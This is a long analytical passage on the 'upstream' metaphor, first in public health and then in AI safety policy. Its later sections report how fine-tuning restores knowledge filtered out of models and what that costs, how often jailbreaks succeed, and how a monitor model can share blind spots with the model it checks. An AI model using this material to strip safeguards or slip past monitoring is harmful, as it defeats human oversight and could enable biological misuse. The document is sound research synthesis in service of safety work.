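An invented example shows what a position on the path leaves open. Half of a population lives under some condition, perhaps bad housing, that raises the share of people with a harmful exposure, perhaps mould, from 20% to 60%. The exposure raises the risk of a disease from 1% to 10%. Across the whole population, 40% of people have the exposure, so

disease rate = 1% + 0.4 × 9% = 4.6%

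A government could intervene upstream by removing the condition. Exposure would then fall to 20% everywhere, and the disease rate would be 1% + 0.2 × 9% = 2.8%. The government could instead intervene downstream by offering a treatment that removes 90% of the excess risk, the 9 percentage points that exposure adds. The disease rate would be 1% + 0.4 × 0.9% = 1.36% if everyone received the treatment, and 2.98% if half did.

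| | People under the condition | Everybody else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 6.4% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Remove the condition | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Treat everyone | 1.54% | 1.18% | 1.36% |
| Treat half of each group | 3.97% | 1.99% | 2.98% |
| Treat only people outside the condition | 6.4% | 1.18% | 3.79% |

The treatment does better if it reaches more than about 56% of people, and removing the condition does better otherwise. Neither result depends on which measure is upstream. The treatment can do better because it also helps people who would have had the exposure anyway. This is an advantage of acting close to the outcome, after several causal routes have joined. The example leaves out other diseases caused by bad housing, which acting further back may also reduce.

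The last row of the table shows a treatment that only the better-off half can get. It reduces total cases but widens the gap between the two groups from 3.6 percentage points to more than 5. Removing the condition closes the gap, although a fifth of people are still exposed. Graham (2004), in *Social Determinants and Their Unequal Distribution*, warns against confusing the social factors that affect health with the processes that distribute those factors unequally. In the example, the exposure harms people and the condition determines who is exposed more.

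Comparing how much of the disease each cause is responsible for doesn't settle the matter, because the shares overlap. Removing the condition would prevent 39% of cases, and removing the exposure altogether would prevent 78%. These add up to 117% because the condition works through the exposure, so some cases count towards both. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, criticises researchers who force the causes of health to add up to 100%, and notes that clear refutations of this error go back 80 years. A pie chart that attributed 40% of the disease to housing and 60% to everything else would misrepresent even this simple example.

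### Pushing and falling

People who use the river story also disagree about its original purpose. McMahon cites the Swedish sociologist Olle Lundberg, who says it was about timing. The doctor acts after people are in the water, and prevention means acting before. If so, it is misleading to call societal causes "upstream" and individual causes "downstream", because teaching people to swim would be as much upstream as arresting whoever pushes them. Lundberg's reading fits the plot of the story better than it fits McKinlay's essay, since McKinlay used the story to introduce an attack on companies and regarded most advice to healthy people as downstream.

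McMahon reviewed 24 articles on health inequalities that used the upstream/downstream metaphor to argue for what should be done. Their authors all rejected the view that poor health is mainly a problem of individual behaviour, but they disagreed widely about what to do instead.

| What the authors argued for | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for the whole population | 4 | Smoke-free laws |
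| Redistribution | 4 | Higher incomes for low-wage workers |
| Programmes that deal with social norms and power | 2 | HIV prevention that allows for women who have little say over sex |
| Political literacy and advocacy | 5 | Teaching medical students to campaign |
| Local action with communities | 3 | Residents leading campaigns on air pollution |
| Systems thinking | 2 | Nurses trying to change the goals of their institutions |
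| A wider range of research methods | 4 | Evaluating policies that don't suit a controlled trial |

The articles in the first three rows recommend policies and programmes, while the other 14 are about how people should work. McMahon did not try to find every relevant article and describes the result as one possible reading, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each view is. Still, the range of views shows that two people who agree to "go upstream" may mean very different things by it.

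McMahon suggests that whether the metaphor is accurate matters less than whether it persuades a wider audience. That is reasonable if the aim is to get people interested in the causes of ill health, but less so if a government is using the word "upstream" to choose between a smoking ban and a higher minimum wage, since the table shows that both have been called upstream.

Van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?*, treat blame as the most important meaning of "upstream". They observe that people now commonly talk about victims falling into the river, whereas in McKinlay's version somebody pushes them. The natural remedy for falls is a fence or more care near the edge, but the remedy for pushing is to stop whoever does it. They think the newer wording encourages people to blame the victims and suits companies that sell harmful products.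 They cite an estimate that tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels account for at least a third of preventable deaths worldwide each year.

The historian Robert Proctor describes how the tobacco industry tries to push causation as far downstream as possible. If researchers and the public focus on smokers' choices or on what happens in smokers' cells, fewer people ask about the companies' decisions.

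Van Schalkwyk and colleagues also have some reservations about McKinlay's own picture, in which companies push people into a river. They suggest calling the river a canal, because a river is natural and companies help to create the dangerous conditions as well as pushing people into them. Someone on the bank could also see the pushing, but companies do much of their lobbying in private.

Their evidence that wording matters comes from other metaphors. In experiments they describe, people who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to suggest social reforms, and those who read about it as a "beast" were more likely to suggest tougher policing. They cite no experiment that compares "pushed" with "falling". "Falling" is also sometimes correct. Nobody pushes a child into type 1 diabetes, and in the housing example 1% of people would get the disease without the exposure, perhaps through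 bad luck. Saying "pushed" in every case would assume the answer to a question that somebody ought to investigate.

### Loops have no upstream end

Ross and Kendler's three cases all run in one direction, but some causes affect each other. Frakt gives the example of income and where people live. A family with more money can move to a district with better jobs, and better jobs bring in more money, so income and district are each upstream of the other.

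Adding dates puts particular events in order, but it doesn't make income in general upstream of place in general. For example, a family's income in 2020 affects where it lives in 2022, which affects its income in 2024. This sequence starts with income only because the analyst started looking in 2020. If the analyst had started in 2018, the sequence might have begun with the family's district.

Illness and poverty can form a reinforcing loop of this kind. Suppose that each extra week of illness costs a household £1,000, and that each £1,000 lost causes another half a week of illness because the household cuts back on heating. An infection that causes one week of illness then leads to half a week more, then a quarter, and eventually to two weeks in total. Halving the strength of either link would reduce the total to one and a third weeks, whether the government did it with sick pay that halved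 the loss of income or with help with heating that halved the effect of lost income on health.

It matters where a problem enters the loop. If the household's troubles start with £1,000 in lost wages instead of an infection, the result is one week of illness in total. Help with heating would cut this to a third of a week, but sick pay would cut it only to two thirds, because it arrives too late to prevent the first bout of illness, which the lost wages cause. "Upstream" can therefore describe a cause's position relative to one disturbance, even when the loop itself has no beginning.

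Both measures reduce the gain of the loop, a type of change that Meadows ranks seventh on her list. Her list covers such changes because it classifies measures by what they do to a system, while the river metaphor needs a direction of flow. McMahon reports that critics of the metaphor have made the same complaint about feedback.

Whether a measure is upstream does not determine its place on Meadows' list of twelve places to intervene in a system. In *Systems change for the social determinants of health*, Carey and Crammond (2015) took recommendations from five government and expert reports on health inequalities, including Britain's Black Report and Acheson Report. They kept those that dealt with social, structural, environmental and other upstream causes, and then classified them by Meadows' list. The second step would have been unnecessary if being upstream determined the classification.

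They also left out a sixth report, by an international commission, because it covered so many countries that a recommendation such as good education for young children might require very little change in one country and a new paradigm in another. Early education is equally far upstream in time in both countries, since it comes at the same point in a child's life, but its place on Meadows' list depends on what each country already does. McMahon writes that Carey and Crammond think it is counterproductive to treat upstream change as a matter of system levels, and that they want people to learn more about how different actions provoke change within a system.

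Carey and Crammond also used a shorter scheme that condenses Meadows's twelve places to intervene into five levels. *The ENCOMPASS framework*, a guide to evaluating public health programmes, describes the top three levels as paradigm, goals and system structure. Its example for goals is food prices that include the cost of pollution and depleted natural resources. Meadows would normally rank a price last because it is a number, so the example belongs under goals only if the new prices reflect a new aim for the food system. Someone who knew only that the measure was upstream could not tell whether it changed the system's aim or only its prices.

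### Why upstream measures have less evidence

Four of the articles in McMahon's review describe the "inverse evidence law" mentioned earlier as a problem. According to these articles, downstream measures are easier to test, partly because they have clear definitions and measurable outcomes.

The housing example shows that part of the difficulty is the number of people a trial needs. A trial of the treatment among people with the exposure would compare a 10% risk of disease with a 1.9% risk. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level), it would need about 130 people in each group. A trial of removing the condition would compare a 6.4% risk with a 2.8% risk among people who live under it. The difference is smaller because many of them never had the exposure and others would have it even if the condition were removed. That trial would need about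 530 people in each group, and more in practice, because a government usually has to change conditions for a whole town at once. It would probably also take longer, leaving more time for something else to change the result.

Some medical journals add to the problem. Ross and Kendler quote the Journal of the American Medical Association's instructions to use causal language, including the word "effect", only for randomised trials. An author who followed them could write that a pill reduces deaths, but only that a pesticide ban was associated with fewer deaths.

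McKinlay argued in 1998 that researchers should instead match the method to the level of the intervention. Research on smoking offers a good precedent. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that the same inherited constitution could make people both want to smoke and develop the disease. Only a trial that assigned young people to smoke for decades could have refuted him conclusively. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts that researchers rejected his idea without such a trial, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades of smoking becoming widespread, and people's inherited constitutions don't change that fast. A 1996 study of identical twins in which only one of each pair smoked did find more lung cancer among the smokers, but the argument was long over by then.

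Trends over time are usually weak evidence of a cause, because many things change together. They were strong evidence against Fisher's explanation because it required something that could not have happened. Supporters of an upstream measure can look for similar evidence, such as the abrupt drop in suicides after Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, but the lack of a trial is not evidence that the measure works. Without trials, it is also unclear how anyone could know that the least-studied measures are the most effective, as the "inverse evidence law" claims.

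## The argument that model training is upstream

When people in AI call model training "upstream", they usually mean that it comes earlier in a supply chain, as a flour mill is upstream of a bakery. That order alone doesn't show that changing a model prevents more harm than changing the products built on it. The argument also needs claims about models, developers and safeguards, some of which are better supported than others.

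### Two kinds of safety work

McDermid and colleagues come from safety engineering, a field that dates from around 1950, when engineers faced the risks of space flight and new military equipment. Safety engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a hospital pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. They trace the hazard back to possible faults, such as a sticking valve, and also work forwards from known faults to their effects. They then add backups so that no single fault can cause the hazard. They present their evidence in a safety case, an argument that the system is acceptably safe for one use in one kind of place. McDermid and colleagues call all this downstream safety.

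Upstream safety assesses what a model can do, regardless of what people use it for. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, set levels of capability at which a model might pose more risk in four areas: acting autonomously, biology, cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. To a safety engineer, these capabilities are not hazards yet, because they also have harmless uses. An autonomous model might acquire computers to run more copies of itself, but it might also look for signs of cancer or generate pictures.

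Expected failure rates also differ greatly between the two fields. Engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. In the evaluations McDermid and colleagues discuss, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) succeeded tens of percent of the time. They add that even this rate might be acceptable in some uses, but the developers' frameworks contain little about how models will be used.

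One of several proposed ways to connect the two kinds of work is to turn the general ways in which models fail into a checklist for particular products. For instance, models tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. Engineers who wanted to use a French self-driving car in Germany would therefore ask whether the road signs differ in appearance, meaning or size, since size affects how far away the car can detect a sign.

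Another approach is to look for failures that a model shares with its safeguards. Suppose a company uses one model to check another. If each misses one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both. But if the developer trained both on the same data, they may miss the same attacks, and then one in ten gets through. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure.

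McDermid and colleagues also sketch a safety case that combines the developer's evidence about the general model with evidence about the product. The shipping regulator would judge the voyage planner, with advice from a national AI regulator that knows about the model. The national regulator would also watch for failures that no single industry's regulator could handle, such as booking systems for every kind of transport going wrong at once.

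### Who is downstream in EU law

The European Union's AI Act also uses "downstream" for a position in the supply chain. A "downstream provider" provides an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or supplied by another company under contract, according to the definition reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. A firm that trains a model and puts it into its own chatbot is therefore both the model's provider and a downstream provider. The Act separately defines a "deployer" as one that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank that buys software to score loan applications.

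A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can also move upstream. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the European Commission's July 2025 guidance makes such a company the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, its duties cover only the modification.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect first, in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office was to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, and Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the political agreement of May 2026 to delay other parts of the Act did not change that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties on high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already have safety rules. The stand-alone systems include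 those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes, and their duties would otherwise have started in August 2026.

For more than a year, the developer of a general model will have to follow the Act's rules, but a company that builds a recruitment tool with that model will not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. This timetable is not evidence of which set of duties will prevent more harm.

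### Four premises

One can state the argument for acting on the model like this:

1. Some hazards come from the model itself.
2. A few developers supply many deployers.
3. A change to a model reaches every use of it.
4. Safeguards that people add later are patchy.

The conclusion is that, for those hazards, changing the model prevents more harm than acting where people use it. McDermid and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because they want both kinds of work. It also doesn't follow from the premises as they stand, because a change to the model can reach every use but make little difference in any.

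### Does the hazard come from the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to get somebody to click on a harmful link. The email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are in the attachment, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

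They make a similar point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and somebody else could add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

Their biological example is weaker. They say that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. A model could help with those steps too, but mostly by answering ordinary questions about biology. But models have improved a lot since they wrote this. By 2025 Anthropic was applying stricter protections to one of its models because it could not rule out that someone with a basic technical education would get significant help from the model in obtaining or making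 biological weapons. If a model can teach a skill that somebody couldn't easily learn elsewhere, at least part of the hazard comes from the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly limit their claim to misuse. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and that models should refuse to produce them. They also think it makes sense to study models for the risk that people will rely on wrong medical or legal advice. Such an error can come directly from the model's weights, as it would if the voyage planner failed to recognise a shoal.

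In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models isn't useless, and Cullen is discussing where to intervene, not whether a model can be safe in itself. A developer can reasonably remove a dangerous skill from a model even if they can't certify that the model is safe.

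The premise is therefore true as worded, since it is limited to "some hazards". It applies well to rare knowledge and plain errors, but not to harm that depends on how someone intends to use an ordinary output.

### A few developers, many deployers

Training a large model is expensive, so most companies that use AI build on someone else's model. Safety measures added during training can therefore reach many products. How much they help depends on whether the harm is an accident or deliberate misuse.

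Suppose twenty developers each supply 5% of the market, and nineteen of them fix a flaw that causes accidents. Few deployers chose their model for the flaw, so the fix covers about 95% of use. But if the nineteen remove a dangerous capability, a person who wants it can go to the twentieth developer. The removal then prevents very little, unless the remaining model is much worse or harder to get. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make it more likely that a capable alternative is easy to get. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites estimates that such models tend to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

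Having few suppliers also spreads mistakes. If a thousand companies build on one model, the same flaw can appear in a thousand products, and safeguards that use the same model may share it. This gives the developer a strong reason to get the model right, and gives deployers a reason not to assume that the developer has done so.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether acting early in training works better than acting late. They were worried about open-weight models, because people can download them and fine-tune away the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. They reasoned that it should be harder to teach a model knowledge it never had than to remove its safeguards.

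The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach biology useful for weapons. Another language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject, and the filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest version removed everything flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small text classifier in the final stage to put back documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

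The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score well on such tests without knowing the biology. With four options, guessing should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge or unrelated skills.

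The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred. One such safeguard, called circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid it, so someone with no bad intentions could remove the protection. The same articles had no such effect on the filtered models.

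Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, which the models used to do well. A filtered model with a web search tool might therefore find what its developer left out. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone against several attacks, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Adding false biology to the training text didn't help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it made them familiar with the subject.

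Filtering also seems to do little about toxic language or a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest precise facts come from a few documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge and can come from almost anywhere. The International AI Safety Report (2026) similarly says filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

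The experiment compares earlier and later changes to a model. It doesn't compare changing a model with controlling its use, so it supports only part of the argument. The result with supplied passages even counts against the argument, because deployers usually decide whether to connect a model to a search tool.

### How much does it cost to undo?

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a ten-thousand-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models would take close to ten hours on a single modern chip and cost about $50.

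They ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed virus proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. On virus proteins, filtering hurt the larger models more, because the unfiltered models improved quickly with size while the filtered ones improved slowly. The two did about equally well on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost only about $80 in computing time.

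O'Brien and colleagues had expected computing to be cheap and argued that the data might be the real obstacle. The dataset and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make, and a dataset of dangerous material might be harder to assemble. This is plausible for specialist knowledge that few people have written down. But the virus protein sequences came from a public database, so the difficulty of assembling data gives no protection there.

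More precise filtering might help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. A model trained on unfiltered text needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

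Resistance to fine-tuning grew much less than 7,000-fold. The model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover the knowledge as a model whose developers had tried to erase it after training. The model trained with the best version of the finer filter needed 13 times as many. The advantage of acting early therefore depends heavily on the filtering method.

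Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the text and also push the model away from the unwanted knowledge throughout training. With medicine again as the unwanted knowledge, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the cost of an attack rose in proportion, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, which would deter a curious teenager more than a criminal organisation.

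All these models are small, and none of the experiments measured whether anybody could do real harm with them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering. It is also unknown whether they could work out dangerous information from harmless text. For now, the evidence favours filtering over later repairs to an open-weight model, but it does not support relying on filtering to stop somebody who has the right data and a hundred dollars.

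### Safeguards after release

Deployment-level safeguards vary a good deal too. A classifier that checks requests to a developer's service can block many attacks, but someone who has downloaded the model's weights can run the model without it. One hospital may check every answer from a model while another checks none.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people still underrate such safeguards. A developer that runs its own service can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which give much more evidence of bad intent than a single request. They also want defences at the places where attackers use a model's output. An email scanner, for example, checks messages no matter which model or person wrote them. In this case the downstream measure has the wider reach, because it acts where all the routes to the harm meet. The drawback is that everybody else must buy the scanners and learn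 to distrust realistic photographs.

The patchiness of safeguards is also a reason to improve them. Critics of the focus on developers use the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety work is finished where the product is made. Airlines have their own safety staff, even though other companies build the aircraft. In 2011, American regulators told banks to test the financial models they use, including those they buy. A system's operators see things that its maker can't, such as which staff have stopped reading the warnings.

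These comparisons show that operators need people who understand safety, but not that operators matter more than makers. Regulators also certify an aircraft's design before any airline may fly it, and a careful crew can't make up for a badly designed wing. Similarly, some AI work requires access to the weights and the training process, and most people with that access work for the developers.

### Ten thousand deployments

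Even a perfect model-level measure takes time to reach everyone. People who have downloaded the old weights can keep using them, so a better model at first affects only new products, just as New York's hot-water rule affected only new and renovated apartments.

Leave that aside and suppose that 10,000 organisations use the same model. A change to the model would cut harm by 30% in all of them. A deployment-level measure, such as having a trained person approve each decision, would cut harm by 90% but only in 100 of them. The share of all harm that each removes is

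share removed = reduction where the measure applies × share of harm that occurs there

The model change always removes 30% of the harm because it applies everywhere. The effect of the deployment measure depends on how much of the harm occurs in the 100 places.

| | Harm spread evenly | 100 deployments carry 70% of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model change in all 10,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Deployment measure in 100 | 0.9% | 63% |
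| Both | 30.6% | 74.1% |

(The last row assumes that the deployment measure still removes 90% of whatever harm the model change leaves in the 100 places.)

The two measures work equally well when the 100 deployments account for a third of the harm. If they account for more, the deployment measure works better. The same arithmetic led Rose to favour small changes for everybody when harm is spread thinly. Harm from a model that drafts advertisements, advises on drug doses and controls machinery is probably not spread thinly, because a mistake does far more damage in some of these uses than in others.

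But the deployment measure depends on a regulator finding the 100 most harmful deployments. If the regulator finds only half of them and spends the rest of its effort on 50 ordinary ones, the measure removes about 32% of the harm, hardly more than the model change. A regulator can guess fairly well that hospitals and power stations belong on the list, but it is harder to guess which of thousands of chatbots somebody in a mental health crisis will use. The model change needs no such list, which is its great advantage when nobody knows where the harm will occur.

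The 30% is also an assumption, and it may vary between uses. Filtering biology out of a model might nearly eliminate one rare hazard and do nothing for loan applicants. A single average for a model change hides any such variation, and could hide a use in which the change makes things worse.

### Blunter further upstream

A measure that affects every harmful use of a model also affects every helpful use. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law and AI, includes among its design principles that interventions become blunter the further upstream they are. The guide also warns that restricting a model's offensive capabilities may degrade its beneficial ones.

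One account of the AI supply chain divides it into seven stages. Model developers come fourth, after chip makers, cloud computing companies and data suppliers, and before the companies that deploy applications, the platforms that support them and the end users. Limiting chip sales would be blunter than changing one model, because it would hold back a model for designing vaccines as well as one for designing weapons.

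A change to the model reaches every deployment, including those that don't need it, and the resulting loss of usefulness can cancel the advantage of that reach. Suppose the change makes the model 1% less useful in each of the 10,000 deployments. The total loss is the same as if 100 average deployments had become completely useless. A deployment measure that made the model 20% less useful in 100 deployments would cause only a fifth of that loss. Whether the model change is still worth making depends on how much harm there was to begin with.

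In the final stage of training, the list of terms in O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 9.36% of documents. The classifier would have removed only 4.96%, keeping nearly half of what the list discarded. Yet the models' scores in other subjects didn't fall. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medicine, found a small loss in the neighbouring subject of biology and none in subjects further away. Filtering thus seems to do unintended harm mainly in areas close to the topic being removed, which is still a problem for vaccine researchers, who work in those areas.

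The reach of model training also makes it dangerous when misused. *Position* (2026), a paper on how techniques for making models safer could help censors, points out that filtering lets whoever controls the training data suppress information they dislike. If they alter public data, they can also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. A government that wanted people to forget a massacre would find it easier to act once, upstream, than in 10,000 places.

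A deployment-level measure can reduce what legitimate users lose to a model-level one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company which keeps its weights private could filter dangerous biology out of a model, then give approved researchers access to a database that contains it. Their experiment showed that the filtered model can use what it reads, so the researchers would get most of the benefit. This works only while the company controls who has access, because if it releases the weights, anyone with the right papers can supply the missing knowledge.

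## The argument that institutions and incentives are upstream

Budgets, deadlines and competitors influence whether a developer filters biology out of a model and whether it releases the weights. Some writers therefore place "upstream" further back than training, in these pressures. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise model-first safety for neglecting how people later use the model. Others criticise it for neglecting what happens before training. McKinlay similarly shifted attention from smokers to the companies that sold them cigarettes.

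The argument has three premises:

1. Developers' training choices respond to competition, revenue, law and culture.
2. When a safety measure goes against those pressures, the developer weakens it over time or its rivals leave it out.
3. Some harms arise even though every model behaves as its developer intended.

The conclusion is that changing the pressures prevents more harm than changing the models. The first premise is hard to deny, since developers are organisations with investors and lawyers. But a pressure can affect a choice even if nobody can change the pressure, so the conclusion depends mostly on the other two premises.

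### Who decides what a model learns

In November 2023 a workshop at Stanford brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and ethics in AI. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that one of the organisers, the philosopher Seth Lazar, wanted technical work to go with an equally good understanding of incentives and power relations.

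Much of the discussion was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of fine-tuning. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The result depends on whom the developer asks and what it tells them to consider. Many participants felt that this method comes too late in a model's development. That complaint could support either side, because a developer can act earlier without any change in the institutions around it, by changing the training data as O'Brien and colleagues did.

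One project presented at the workshop tested whether it matters who writes a model's rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a model and propose new ones. They kept the principles with enough support, then fine-tuned one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's list showed less bias on one test, though the difference was small.

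Changing who decides therefore changed the model, but only slightly. It was also a weak test of the first premise, because Anthropic had chosen to take part and its revenue and competitors stayed the same. The audience at another talk raised a harder problem: companies test their own models and may mainly want more profitable ones.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a mathematical argument, developed with Simon Zhuang, for including more people. In it, a person cares about several things but can give a computer a score that counts only some of them. Under fairly mild assumptions, a computer that keeps raising the score will take resources from whatever the score leaves out, until the result is arbitrarily bad for that person. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the person with a group whose members each care about something different. If the score leaves out one member's concern, that member ends up worse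 off than before. Some in the audience doubted how well this applies to real systems, because it assumes the things people care about are independent. For example, a delivery app scored only on speed might still protect drivers' rest a little, since exhausted drivers are slow.

Institutions also affect who bears the burden of a safety measure. Misra and Mitra (2024), in *Navigating AI Safety*, point out that developers now routinely remove harmful material from their datasets, and that the workers who do this are often underpaid, have little say and are harmed by the work. A developer could improve its model this way while leaving those workers worse off.

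### Working back from the harm

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes a way of choosing where to act. It argues that each company now reduces hazards in its own component and that these reductions may not add up to less harm. It compares this with New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system because a levee had broken, but run-down public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

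The essay proposes that policymakers start with a harm, map the people, organisations and technology that produce it, and then look for points where someone could act. At each point, they would ask who has the independence, expertise and practical capacity to act, and who represents the people affected. The essay applies this method to sexual images that people make or share without the consent of the person shown. Companies and the US government had already acted on this problem at many points.

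| Place to act | Who acts | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developers and data providers | Keep such images out of datasets |
| Model | Model developers | Test the model repeatedly and train or filter it so that it doesn't produce them |
| Software sharing | GitHub | Ban tools designed for making them |
| Payments | Payment companies | Limit services to businesses that produce or publish them |
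| Search | Microsoft | Pilot a way to remove copies of images that victims have reported |
| Law | Congress | Let victims sue, and make websites remove images when victims notify them |

Some of these measures are voluntary promises, and listing them doesn't show that abuse has fallen. But an analyst who draws the system boundary around the model would miss many of them. A payment company, for example, can make it harder to profit from the images, whichever model produced them.

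Much of the essay supports the first kind of criticism, about the context of use. For example, it calls for companies that deploy AI to deal with the risks of their own uses. But it also explains why developers may be the wrong people to decide what counts as safe. They are not independent, and company routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants to find. If a regulator lets developers choose their own tests, they will tend to choose ones that suit their engineers, and the result is self-regulation.

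*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) seems to disagree with the Knight essay about where regulators focus. The Knight essay says AI governance pays too much attention to models. *The Digital Gorilla* cites a mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on the late stages of a system's life, such as deployment and monitoring, and argues that they neglect "upstream power concentration". Both can be right, because a law can apply only once a product is on sale and still concern only the technology. In that case, nobody examines who controls the money and computers needed to build it.

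### The cost of being careful

The second premise is that safety measures don't last if they go against a developer's interests. The computer scientist David Krueger gives an economic reason in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Safety costs money, and the safety of humanity is a common good, so the company that pays for it gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average. The owner's own chance of dying is one in a million, which many people would accept for far less than a billion dollars. If a million companies each built such a system, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

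Krueger also argues that better alignment, meaning success in getting a model to do what people want, could make this worse for a while. Nobody wants to deploy a model that hardly works, but as a model improves, it becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies then have a strong reason to use it. He calls this stage the "ditch of danger". His argument implies that a partial improvement in a model can increase total risk if it leads to much wider use. For example, if a developer halves the failure rate and customers respond by using the model three times as much, the number of failures rises by half.

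Keeping people in charge of decisions also takes time. An organisation may discuss a result for weeks before acting on it, while an AI system could act in milliseconds. A company that keeps people in charge could therefore fall far behind one that doesn't, even if both use the same model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy provides a partial test of the second premise. The company published the first version in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

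Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how firm the promise had been, in a discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One thought an earlier statement that developers would delay "if needed" could hardly have meant "unless others don't". But that statement also included a warning that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix contains further commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and it still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

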